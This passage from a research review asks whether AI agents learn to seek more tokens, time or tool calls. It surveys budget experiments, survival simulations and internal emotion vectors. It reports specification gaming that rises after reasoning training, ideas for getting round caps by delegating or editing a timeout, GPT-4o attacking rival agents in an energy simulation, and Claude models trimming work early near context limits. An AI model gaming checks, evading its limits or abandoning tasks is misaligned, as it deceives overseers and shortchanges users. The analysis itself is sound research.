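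A language model often has indirect evidence of its limits. Its prompt contains its previous turns, and Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is as useful as remaining time if the limit never changes. A model always trained under the same turn cap could therefore learn when to submit by keeping track of its previous turns. The counter in SWE-Master makes this easier. A 20-minute timeout is much harder to learn from because an agent that doesn't check a clock can't tell when a particular run is about to end, though it can learn to work faster in general.

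Pardo and colleagues also distinguish tasks that really end at the time limit from those that developers interrupt for convenience. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of a state partly from the estimated value of the next one. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, and the discount factor is 0.99. If it can stay upright forever, its current state is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. If training treats a timeout as a true ending, the estimate from the last step is only 1. A robot without a clock can't distinguish the last step from any other, so its estimate drifts to some average of the two values.

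The remedy is to add the estimated value of the state the robot had reached to the last step's reward, as though the episode had continued. The last step then gives 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. With this correction, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. When the time limit was part of the task, a robot that could observe the time remaining learned to throw itself forward at the end.

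Most of the recipes above don't have this distortion, because they use the final reward of the whole episode and don't estimate what would have followed. T1 trains a separate network to estimate values, but also passes the full final reward back through the run. The distinction between a real ending and an interruption still matters, because if users will give an agent more time than it had in training, scoring truncated runs as failures teaches it to hurry unnecessarily. Filtering out truncated runs avoids this, but also discards whatever the model could have learned from them.

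### Charging for tool calls

Developers can also charge for tool calls before the agent reaches a cap. In Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, the reward is a tool score multiplied by 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one. Let *m* be the number of calls in an attempt, and *n* the fewest calls in any correct attempt found so far. In the version that compares a group of attempts, when *n* is above zero, the score simplifies to

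tool score = sin(π*m* ÷ (*m* + *n*))

If *n* is 2, a correct answer earns 1 with two calls, 0.87 with four and 0.71 with six. A different formula applies when the model has already answered the question without tools:

tool score = cos(π*m* ÷ (2*m* + *c*))

Here *c* is the cap on calls. With a cap of four, a correct answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one and 0.5 with four.

In practice, the sine formula only discourages extra calls, so *n* does not act as a set point. The formula also gives a lower score when *m* is below *n*, but a correct answer with fewer calls would become the new *n*, and an incorrect answer gets no reward anyway. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a tool reward that shrinks with the distance from the smallest number of calls in a successful run, so among successful runs it also only discourages extra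 calls.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with Search-R1, which rewards only correct answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Search-R1 averaged 3.74 searches, close to its cap of four. The same model trained with the penalty for tool calls averaged 1.46 searches and answered 38.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 38.0 per cent under Search-R1. Training for correct answers alone had produced many searches that the model didn't need. This is a habit of using up an allowance, not of trying to enlarge it. It can develop without any attraction to searching, because a reward for correct answers doesn't discourage unnecessary searches.

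The penalty for tool calls sometimes reduced accuracy. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 40.3 to 35.5 per cent. The version that compares groups of attempts raised the same model's accuracy from 40.4 to 44.4 per cent with 29 per cent fewer searches. *AdaTIR* (2026) found that Wang and colleagues' reward lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by as much as 14.2 per cent when one call was allowed. AdaTIR's own penalty, which depends on the difficulty of the problem, cut calls by 44.4 per cent on AIME and raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points.

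Multiplying by correctness mattered because when Wang and colleagues added the tool score to the reward instead, the model collected reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. Like the length rewards, the multiplied reward produced a lasting habit of using less, and this habit extended beyond the training questions. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, which were not in the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.43 searches, compared with 1.70 for the group-trained version of Search-R1, and was slightly more accurate.

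*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalizes only tool calls above an allowance, which grows with the number of calls in a reference solution. The reward also gives credit for each reference step the agent covers, and extra calls raise the chance of covering one. Removing the penalty lowered the agent's overall score on three tests by about 9 points. A penalty can therefore counter an incentive to overuse tools created by the rest of the reward.

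A developer could also set the reward to zero whenever the total cost exceeds a fixed budget. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, define such a reward but argue that training on it is impractical because the available tools and their prices keep changing. They leave the model unchanged and control the budget with separate software, which predicts the cost of the model's plan and blocks calls that seem likely to lead to overspending. If a tool costs 2 units per call and has a 50 per cent chance of giving the agent the result it needs, the software predicts a cost of 4 units.

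### Moves that stretch a budget

None of these rewards lets the agent obtain more turns, time or calls, because the caps are fixed during an episode. The agent can, however, free space in its context window by summarizing what is there. Suppose it has filled 90,000 tokens of a 100,000-token window and replaces them with a 5,000-token summary. It now has 95,000 tokens of free space instead of 10,000, but the 5,000 tokens it spent writing the summary count toward any cap on total tokens.

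*ECHO* (2026) describes how to train an agent whose run is split into several segments. A new segment can be started by a fixed rule, for example when the text reaches a certain length, or by the model's own actions. Every segment is given the advantage of the whole run, so if a successful run includes a summary the model chose to make, training reinforces that choice along with everything else in the run.

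*LexiHorizon* (2026) uses a more drastic refill. When a search agent passes a token threshold without finishing, the harness discards its current line of search and restarts from the original question, up to a maximum number of resets per run. With a threshold of 20,000 tokens and two resets, an agent could write about 60,000 tokens but never have more than about 20,000 of its own in view. The agent can bring on a reset by continuing to write, but the harness controls when it happens.

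Some harnesses also let an agent hand work to a second agent with its own context window, or start a job in the background. Whether this gets around a limit depends on what the limit covers. If a cap applies only to the main agent's calls, the agent can use two calls to start two helpers with 20 searches each, for a total of 40 searches. If the cap covers the helpers too, delegation saves no calls, although it may still save time. A background job can outlast the timeout on a single command, but not the limit on the whole run.

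A learned habit of stretching limits would most plausibly begin with actions such as summarising or delegating. This is an inference from how the learning signal works, not an experimental finding. Under a fixed cap, no action brings more budget, so training has no such action to reinforce. When the agent can summarise or delegate, it can make more room, and on long tasks the attempts that do so may succeed more often. Training can then make these actions more common without rewarding the extra room directly, because all the actions in an attempt share the same advantage.

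The model might learn to make room in its context only when it needs to, or it might learn to summarise and delegate at every opportunity. The agent that collected useless keys had trained in mazes where keys were nearly always useful, and an agent trained only on very long tasks would likewise find summarising and delegating nearly always useful. Short tasks would discourage this habit if the unnecessary steps lost information, used up turns or reduced the reward. When a fixed rule triggers every summary, the model may learn to write better summaries but gets no practice in choosing when to write one.

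A habit of summarising need not lead an agent to extend a limit without permission. But if an agent could edit its own timeout during training, a reward based only on the final tests would reinforce a successful run that included the edit as much as one that finished within the original time. SWE-Master's environment already blocks two commands that could reveal a solution in a project's history, and an editable timeout would need similar protection.

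## Controlled tests of how agents respond to a visible budget

The agents in the previous section trained under fixed caps and could not request a larger budget. In controlled tests, researchers can let an agent request more and see whether it does.

### A counter and a tool for requesting tokens

Ramp, a company that sells software for controlling business spending, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 2026 and described the test in *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*. The model worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repair problems. The harness, mini-swe-agent, gave the model only a command line, so that the results would reflect the model rather than elaborate software around it. Each run started with 50,000 tokens. A run that used them up needed approval to continue, and without approval it stopped and the task failed.

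Ramp first added a live counter to the prompt showing how many tokens the agent had used and how many remained, with a warning that exceeding the budget would fail the task. Agents built on several families of models never mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages, and their success rates, average spending and number of turns did not change meaningfully. Ramp then told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens, and again saw no change. Finally, Ramp added a request_more_budget tool alongside the counter. The agent never used the tool in more than 5,000 turns.

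This is evidence against a general appetite for tokens. The agent had a running count and an easy way to ask for more tokens, but it never asked. An agent that valued tokens for their own sake should have done so. The result also counts against careful instrumental reasoning, because running out meant failure and more tokens were therefore valuable to an agent close to its limit. Ramp later collected 50 tasks on which a run that had reached the limit would have succeeded with a larger budget. An agent that tracked its own shortage should have asked for more tokens on some tasks like these.

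The 5,000 turns are weaker evidence than the number suggests. Many of them probably came well before the limit, when the agent had little to gain from a request, and Ramp does not report how many runs got close to it. A model can also use information without mentioning it, although the unchanged spending suggests that this one did not. The agent may have ignored the counter rather than noticed a shortage and decided not to ask. Other models may be more responsive, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to be when it wraps up work early near the end of its context window.

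Ramp suggests that training doesn't reward models for frugality, so they never learn to connect a decision with the resources it uses. That can't be true of every model, since some are trained with penalties for length or tool calls, which reward frugality. Ramp gives no evidence about how OpenAI trained GPT-5.4.

### Approving more tokens when asked

Because the agent ignored the budget, Ramp made it decide at the limit whether to extend the budget or stop. In one version of the prompt, calling the decision tool with no further instruction extended the budget, and stopping required an explicit "deny". The agent approved more spending 97 per cent of the time. When Ramp presented the two options neutrally, approval fell to 79 per cent.

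These rates may look like an appetite for tokens, but an agent that cared only about its task would approve too. If *p* is the probability that the run will succeed with more tokens, then

value of approving = *p*, value of denying = 0

Approving is better whenever *p* is above zero. Ramp makes the same point when it calls denial "self-sabotage" on a task the agent has instructions to finish. An agent that wanted tokens for their own sake would also approve, so approvals don't distinguish that motive from wanting to finish the task. The refusals are more informative because neither motive predicts them. Under neutral wording the agent refused about a fifth of the time, and a small change in wording moved the result by 18 percentage points. The agent was probably responding to the wording of the question as well as to its budget.

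Ramp then gave the decision to a separate model, called a controller. The controller saw the task, the tokens used, the files changed, the tests run and the commands executed, but not the coding agent's opinion of its own progress. This time stopping had a value, because denying more tokens always earned half a point. Approving earned 1 point if the run went on to succeed and 0 if it failed, so the controller should approve only when *p*, the chance of success, is above one half. Ramp tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 100 stopped runs, half of which would have succeeded with more tokens. Always approving, always denying and guessing would each be right half the time.

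The controllers were right in 49 to 67 per cent of cases. Ramp writes that four of the six approved almost every time, but its own accuracy figures imply that each of the six approved in only 53 to 59 per cent of cases. GPT-5.4 approved in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 79 per cent as a coding agent under neutral wording. The two tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but one would expect a lower rate once refusing carries some reward.

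When Ramp supplied the actual chance of success on each task, every controller made the right choice every time. They could do the arithmetic but could not judge from the state of the work whether more tokens would help. Advice also strongly affected their choices. Accuracy ranged from 64 to 100 per cent when "a colleague" made a correct recommendation, and from 6 to 52 per cent when the recommendation was wrong. A model can therefore approve more tokens because of a suggestion in its prompt rather than any stable attitude to tokens.

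Ramp concludes that businesses need spending controls outside the agent, and it sells such controls. This commercial interest is no reason to reject the measurements. However, Ramp lists its robustness checks, which include changing the coding model and rephrasing the prompts, without giving their results, so readers have to trust its claim that the findings hold more widely.

### A counter that came with advice

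Google's tests of visible budgets had quite different results. The web-searching agent that barely changed its behaviour when its cap rose from 30 to 100 searches had no count of its remaining calls. Liu and colleagues added a count called Budget Tracker, which shows after each tool result how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain. The opening prompt also gives instructions for each budget level. With at least 70 per cent left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once. Between 10 and 30 per cent, it should send one tightly focused query, and below 10 per cent it should avoid the nearly exhausted tool unless another call is essential.

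The tests covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on three sets of difficult search questions, with a cap of 100 calls for each tool. Accuracy was higher with the tracker in all nine combinations of model and question set, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent. With the tracker and a cap of only 10, it scored 12.8 per cent, about the same as with a cap of 100 and no tracker, and used 8.5 searches per question instead of 14.2.

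The gain was much larger in a test that used the same repair problems and harness as Ramp's. Gemini 3 Flash Preview attempted all 500 problems with a cap on tool calls.

| Cap on calls | Solved without tracker (%) | Solved with tracker (%) | Calls used without tracker | Calls used with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8 | 55.4 | 46.0 | 45.7 |
| 60 | 53.2 | Not tested | 50.7 | Not tested |
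| 70 | 63.0 | 70.0 | 53.6 | 55.1 |

Without the tracker, ten extra calls raised the success rate by 16.4 points, and the next ten raised it by 9.8, so many runs must have run out of calls just short of a working repair. The tracker raised the success rate about as much as the first ten extra calls did, without the agent using more calls. It probably helped the agent submit its repair in time, although Liu and colleagues did not measure this directly.

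Several differences could explain why this counter helped and Ramp's did not. Ramp counted tokens, and a model can't easily tell how many tokens its next step will take, whereas it can plan its next ten commands. The models were also different. The most important difference may be that Google's prompt included advice on how to work at each budget level, while Ramp's counter gave only the consequence of running out. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to "budget awareness", but they don't report testing the count without the advice, so the model may just have been following instructions. Either way, the agent made better use of a fixed allowance, which is the appropriate response to a plain budget.

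On customer-service tasks, showing the agent its remaining budget reduced the number of calls it made when calls were scarce and raised it slightly when they were plentiful. With a cap of 10 calls, Gemini 2.5 Flash used 5.4 instead of 6.3, and its average success rate rose from 47.8 to 55.5 per cent. With a cap of 50, it used 6.8 instead of 6.6, leaving more than 40 unused, and its success rate rose from 59.0 to 63.2 per cent.

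Liu and colleagues also built a larger system called BATS, which makes the model keep a plan and check its answers. After each proposed answer, the model decides whether to accept it, continue along the same path or start on a different one, depending partly on the remaining budget. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a cap of 100, BATS scored 24.6 per cent on BrowseComp at about $1.10 per question, while the basic agent scored 12.6 per cent at about 10 cents. BATS made 87 searches per question because the software kept starting new attempts until a budget ran out, even after the model had accepted an answer.

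In another test, the harness replied to each answer with a reminder that the agent had tool budget left and should use it. The run continued until the agent had declined to call a tool five times in a row. This setup would have given an agent with an appetite for tool calls repeated chances to make more.

### What more tokens are worth

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a larger budget helps on different kinds of task. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including GPT-5.4, far larger budgets than testers normally allow. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the harness summarised older text so the run could continue past the context window. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct.

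The table gives the average gain, in points, beyond the usual budget for each set of tasks. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 473,000 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 932,000 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
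| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens added 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were correct and 8.3 when it was not. On software repair, almost all the benefit came within the first 16 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two sets of software tasks by about 25 per cent. The marginal value of tokens on software tasks is therefore high at small budgets and close to zero at large ones.

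In cybersecurity, performance was still improving at much larger budgets. About 8 per cent of AISI's narrow hacking tasks were solved only in runs with at least 10 million tokens. No model could complete a simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability from about 2 hours of human work to about 14.

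Given these results, extra tokens would probably have helped the agent in Ramp's experiment. The limit of 50,000 tokens was about a tenth of the smallest usual budget for SWE-Bench Pro, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of repair problems differ. The agent still made no request for more. If it had, the request would have been easy to explain as instrumental reasoning. Evidence of acquired resource-seeking would have to come from cases where more tokens no longer help, for example from an agent that kept asking for tokens on medical questions after its score had stopped improving.

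Unlike an ideal decision-maker, a model may keep spending tokens after they stop helping, and its answer can get worse. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the last or the first answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most sets of tasks, especially on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

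### Holding a variable near a target

None of these budgets has a set point. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested what language models do when a prompt gives them one. The prompt tells the model that it is an agent in a simulation and gives it readings from "inside the agent's body". At every step, the model chooses how many potatoes to eat. Eating raises the reading, and random changes move it up or down. The model receives its reward as text, and the reward is highest near the target and falls on both sides of it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each task ten times, for 100 steps a run, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are both small and now old.

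With one variable, both models mostly kept it near the stated target, including by stopping when there was too much.

With two variables, runs often began well and then went wrong. In one run by GPT-4o mini, the second variable was about 300 units above its target after 30 steps. The model should have consumed nothing for that variable and waited for random changes to bring it down. Instead, it consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions kept raising the amount until it reached 325 at step 99. By then the variable was 10,984 units above the target. In another run, the model repeatedly consumed 5 units while the second variable climbed from about 30 above its target to more than 130.

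This continued at a cost to reward, which is one of the signs of acquired resource-seeking. But the steady steps of five in one run and the repeated fives in the other suggest a simpler cause. Pihlakas and Kuriakose call it self-imitation drift, in which the model continues the pattern of its recent answers instead of using the readings. That fits the investment simulation by Arike and colleagues, in which a model's earlier responses made it more likely to persist with an outdated aim. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that models fall back on unlimited maximisation, an assumption left over from reinforcement learning. They did not run a test that would separate the two explanations, such as clearing the model's record of its actions mid-run and giving it only the current readings.

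A similar failure occurred with goods that had no upper limit. The model could harvest ten units per step, divided between two goods. Each additional unit of a good brought less reward than the last, so balancing the two was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its harvest fairly evenly for several steps, then put everything into the first good, finishing with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. A hint in the prompt that balance was beneficial helped considerably but did not prevent every failure.

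*BioBlue* presents selected runs and no overall scores, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, explain that averages would hide the failures, because a failure can start at any step and affect either of the two bodily variables. They also say that models neglected one of the variables only in some runs. Counting the failed runs would avoid the problem with averages and show how common the failures are.

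### Gathering energy to survive

Other researchers have built small simulations in which an agent dies if it runs out of energy. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid with scattered energy sources. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1 and producing offspring uses 150. Agents can share energy with others, or kill them and take theirs. The prompt describes the world and the possible actions but includes no instruction to survive.

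The agents still gathered energy. In a world with plenty of it, those built on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had enough and could no longer reproduce, while those built on GPT-4o kept exploring. The first pattern fits an agent that wants energy only for its uses. The second could be a search for surplus energy, but it could equally be a habit of moving around.

In a harsher test, two neighbouring agents started with 20 units each and no source of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models did so in half of theirs. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition and a drop from five attacks to one. Even so, this is a large effect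 for a few words to have on a bodily need. Such sensitivity to wording would be expected if the models were imitating stories, since people in stories also behave differently in a game and in an emergency.

Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, all but one of the eight models did so in every trial. When it led through lethal poison, compliance fell to 33.3 per cent for four of the models, including GPT-4o, but stayed at 100 per cent for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Masumori and Ikegami see the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. However, the models that always complied got only about half as far on the poisoned route as on the safe one, so the poison probably killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, the other models gave up nothing by turning back, and an agent with no fear of death could have made the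 same choice.

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, connected survival directly to tokens. Five agents, built on models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, spend energy whenever they write:

energy cost = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size in billions of parameters)

A 4-billion-parameter model uses 30 units of energy to write 1,000 tokens, and a 9-billion-parameter model uses 45. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions. A correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty, and a wrong answer earns nothing. An agent therefore gains energy from an easy question only if it chooses the question and answers it correctly in fewer than about 6,700 tokens with the smaller model, or about 4,400 with the larger one. An agent that runs out of energy is switched off until another agent donates some.

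This set-up makes tokens more like food than any other in this section. The agent knows its energy level and can replenish it, the level carries over from day to day, and running out stops the agent as well as its task. But energy has no set point, because the prompt tells agents to survive and to maximise energy, so a surplus is never harmful.

Despite this pressure, the larger models used more energy than they earned, even when Hansen and colleagues charged every model the same rate per token. The larger models' higher rate was therefore not the only cause. When the prompt asked agents to maximise their own energy, the three smaller models survived all 30 days in every run of the basic version. When it asked them to maximise the group's total, agents began donating energy to revive others, and some switched themselves off by doing so. Changing one sentence of the prompt would have had less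 effect on agents with a strong need of their own for energy.

Agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) also need energy to survive. They see their remaining energy and lifespan at every step, eat to replenish their energy, and die when either runs out. In *OpenLife* (2026), agents had no assigned task but had to earn enough to keep running under a "budget-based metabolism". The researchers initially set how often each agent woke up but later let the agents change this, so an agent that woke more often would not be breaking a limit.

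In all these worlds, the prompt describes the need. They can show how well a model handles a shortage it has been told about, what it will sacrifice, and how much its behaviour depends on the stated goal. Masumori and Ikegami's results go slightly further, because no one asked their agents to survive. The agents' avoidance of death came from training, most likely from the many texts in which people and animals avoid it. But the prompt still told them that they could die. None of the studies checked whether models trained under tight token budgets behaved differently from other models. A need carried over from that training should also appear in ordinary work, where the prompt mentions neither energy nor death. Ramp's experiment comes closer to testing this, and its agent showed no interest in more tokens.

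### Before and after reasoning training

Researchers can find out what training adds by running the same tests on a model before and after training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, did this for specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. They built eight situations in which a model has an opportunity to game the task. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, the model has to summarise several articles, but the file for one is empty. The checking program accepts any answer in the right format, so a made-up summary would pass, and the study counts making one up as gaming.

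They compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning, as with DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The later model gamed more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. On average, the rate rose by 43 per cent in non-coding situations and by 301 per cent in coding ones. Much of the training used coding problems, so the models may have learned to exploit flawed tests there.

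Greater ability partly explains the increase, because some of the earlier models struggled with the more complicated situations and could not have cheated. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the training had rewarded cheating directly or had taught a general style of reasoning that leads to it. In the pair with the smallest increase, the later model had also received another kind of training.

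Explicit instructions not to use a particular exploit brought the rate of invalid sales close to zero, but they had much less effect when a coding test expected a wrong output and the model could pass only by producing it. Similarly, an agent clearly told that its timeout is deliberate might respect the timeout in one setting and work around it in another, especially where passing tests is the goal.

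A larger reasoning budget had less effect than training. All six models in this comparison gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at high effort.

None of the eight situations let a model obtain more tokens, time or tool calls, so the study can't show that reasoning training makes models attracted to any of them. It does suggest another reason why a trained agent might seek more of them. If a longer timeout would let an agent pass its tests, reasoning training may make it more willing to change the timeout without permission. An increase in such edits after training would not by itself mean that the agent had come to value time.

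## Signs of budget pressure in deployed models and in their internal activity

Developers who build products on a language model sometimes notice it reacting to a shrinking budget, even though they didn't set out to test for this. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes one case, from when the company was adapting its coding agent, Devin, to what was then Anthropic's new model. As Sonnet 4.5 neared the end of its context window, it summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. It also took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it judged the window nearly full, even if plenty of room remained. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", but the name is not evidence of a feeling.

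The model gave precise estimates of its remaining space, but they were consistently too low. Cognition told it not to wrap up early, first at the start of the prompt and then, when that wasn't enough, at the end as well. The company also gave the model a window of 1 million tokens but capped Devin's use at 200,000, and the model then behaved normally.

### Finishing early on a wrong estimate

Suppose Devin has used 150,000 tokens and will stop at 200,000. With a 200,000-token window, the model appears to have a quarter of its space left. With a 1-million-token window, it appears to have 850,000 tokens left, or 85 per cent. Only the apparent space differs, so the early finishing seems to have followed the model's estimate of its budget. An animal that relies on taste makes a similar mistake when it treats saccharin as food.

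When space seemed short, the model used less of it, closing tasks and running fewer tool calls in parallel than it did early in the window. Cognition does not describe it asking for a larger window or looking for a way around the limit. Cognition also does not describe it trying to get rid of the apparent surplus in the larger window, as an agent with a set point might. The lack of such reports is weak evidence, because Cognition wasn't looking for either behaviour and Devin may have offered no way to get more space.

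A plain budget can explain most of this, since it also rewards finishing before the limit. The model may have misjudged how much space it had left but responded appropriately to that estimate.

Sonnet 4.5's note-taking is harder to explain as an attempt to save tokens. The model wrote summary files without being asked, wrote more of them near the end of its context window, and sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. Files outlast the context window, so good notes could help a later session take over. Cognition suspects that Anthropic trained the model to store information this way, and Anthropic introduced a memory tool alongside Sonnet 4.5 in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*. But the notes left out important details, and Devin performed worse when Cognition relied on them instead of Cognition's own summaries.

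Cognition reports that the rebuilt Devin scored 12 per cent higher on the company's own tests, but gives no figures for how often the model stopped early with either window. Its account shows that the behaviour was common enough to need a fix, but not how strong it was.

### Which Claude models see a count

Anthropic calls the automatic count of remaining space "context awareness". At the start of every request, the server sends the model the size of its window. After each tool call it adds an update, such as 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used and 165,000 left. According to Anthropic, the stated size matches the window available to the request. If that was already true in September 2025, the 1-million-token option would have changed the number that Sonnet 4.5 received, which would explain why Cognition's fix worked. It would not explain the low estimates, since the count should be exact, but the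 model may have been estimating between updates.

Claude finished early, which was the opposite of what Anthropic had trained it to do with the count. Training could still have caused this if runs that hit a limit received no reward. Claude could also have been imitating people in a hurry. Cognition's observations fit both explanations.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour. It warned developers that Claude may sometimes "naturally try to wrap up work" near the limit, and recommended telling the model if the harness would summarise or save its context. In a later post on building applications with long-running agents, Anthropic reported that summarising the older part of the conversation was not enough for Sonnet 4.5. The harness had to clear the context window and start a fresh agent with a written handover from the previous one.

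If the behaviour depended only on free space, a summary should have stopped it, because a summary frees space too. The model may still have been able to tell from the summary that it was deep into a long job. After a fresh start, the behaviour did not carry over to the next agent the way an animal's hunger carries over to the next day.

The same post says the next model the team used, Claude Opus 4.5, "largely removed" the behaviour, and the team dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the behaviour was gone. Both attribute the change to the model. However, Anthropic's documentation does not list Opus 4.5 among the models that receive the automatic count, so Opus 4.5 may have stopped finishing early partly because it no longer had a count of the space left.

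Experience with a later model, Claude Fable 5, supports the idea that a visible token count affects behaviour. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its own work. This happens most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide such counts where possible, or else to add a reassurance that begins "You have ample context remaining", whereas reassurance would do little for a hungry animal.

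In these reports, the behavior closest to a request for more budget is suggesting a new session, which would start with an empty window. But the user can refuse the suggestion, and following it would end the current run. An agent that wanted tokens for itself would have little reason to hand its work to another. The suggestion makes more sense as a way to finish the task, or as a habit that the countdown triggers.

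Some early stops are not reactions to a budget. Anthropic separately describes Fable 5 ending a turn by announcing its next step without taking it, and advises developers to tell it to continue. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists early stopping in long agent prompts as a point to watch with Claude Haiku 5.5, and finishing long tasks as one for Fable 5.1, but does not connect either with a visible count.

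For a time, Anthropic also gave the automatic count to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 and later models do not receive it. Developers can still turn on the advisory countdown, called a task budget, for most recent models, including Fable 5.2. It is meant to help the model pace itself and finish tidily, and Anthropic says the model reasons less as the budget runs down. The developer can extend the budget partway through a task, for example when the user asks for more work, but the model cannot.

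Anthropic discourages one kind of countdown and sells another, which makes some sense because finishing sooner is useful when the developer wants to limit spending but a fault when there is room to continue. Its models may respond to a low count in much the same way in both cases. Other developers' models may respond differently, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ignored the counter in Ramp's tests.

### How Anthropic extracted emotion vectors

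Behaviour alone doesn't show what happens inside a model when it detects a shortage. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how emotions are represented inside Sonnet 4.5, the model that Cognition had found finishing early. One of their examples concerns a token budget.

They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt that emotion. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all. The model then read the stories while the researchers recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for every token at each layer of the network. They averaged the activity over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.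 The pattern for an emotion, called its vector, was

"desperate" vector = average activity on the "desperate" stories − average activity across all the emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as characters and a plot. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text. They measured how active a vector is at a token by calculating how far the model's activity there lies in the vector's direction.

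Several checks suggest that the vectors track meaning. Adding the "desperate" vector makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. In another check, researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

The vectors respond to the emotions of fictional characters and users as well as to emotions that would suit Claude's own reply. Activity in the "desperate" vector therefore shows that the concept of desperation is relevant to the text at that point. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that Claude feels anything.

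### A coding session at 501,000 tokens

The token example comes from an internal Anthropic session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The model had used much of its budget without finishing the user's request. In its reasoning it wrote, "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient," and went on to the remaining tasks. The "desperate" vector became more active as the model noted its token use. The "happy" vector was active when the model wrote that the user wanted to continue, and became less active when the model mentioned the tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model associates limited tokens with negative reactions.

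This example comes from one illustrated transcript. The researchers chose their short examples from transcripts in which the vectors were especially active, so the example shows that the reaction can occur but not how often. They also scaled the activity against the strongest values within the same transcript, so a high value means that "desperate" was high relative to the rest of that session and cannot be compared with values from other sessions.

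There is also no comparison session with the same unfinished work and a generous budget. The model may have been reacting to the amount of work left, or the vector may have responded to the urgent wording of the sentence about needing to be efficient. Following the Tylenol check, a researcher could keep the transcript the same, change 501,000 to 50,000, and see whether the "desperate" vector still rises. Changing the stated limit while keeping the number used the same would test whether the vector responds to the remaining budget or only to the size of the number.

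The model's next steps fit Cognition's account. It planned to be efficient and kept working, and the excerpt contains no attempt to get more tokens.

### A reaction to a sentence or a lasting state

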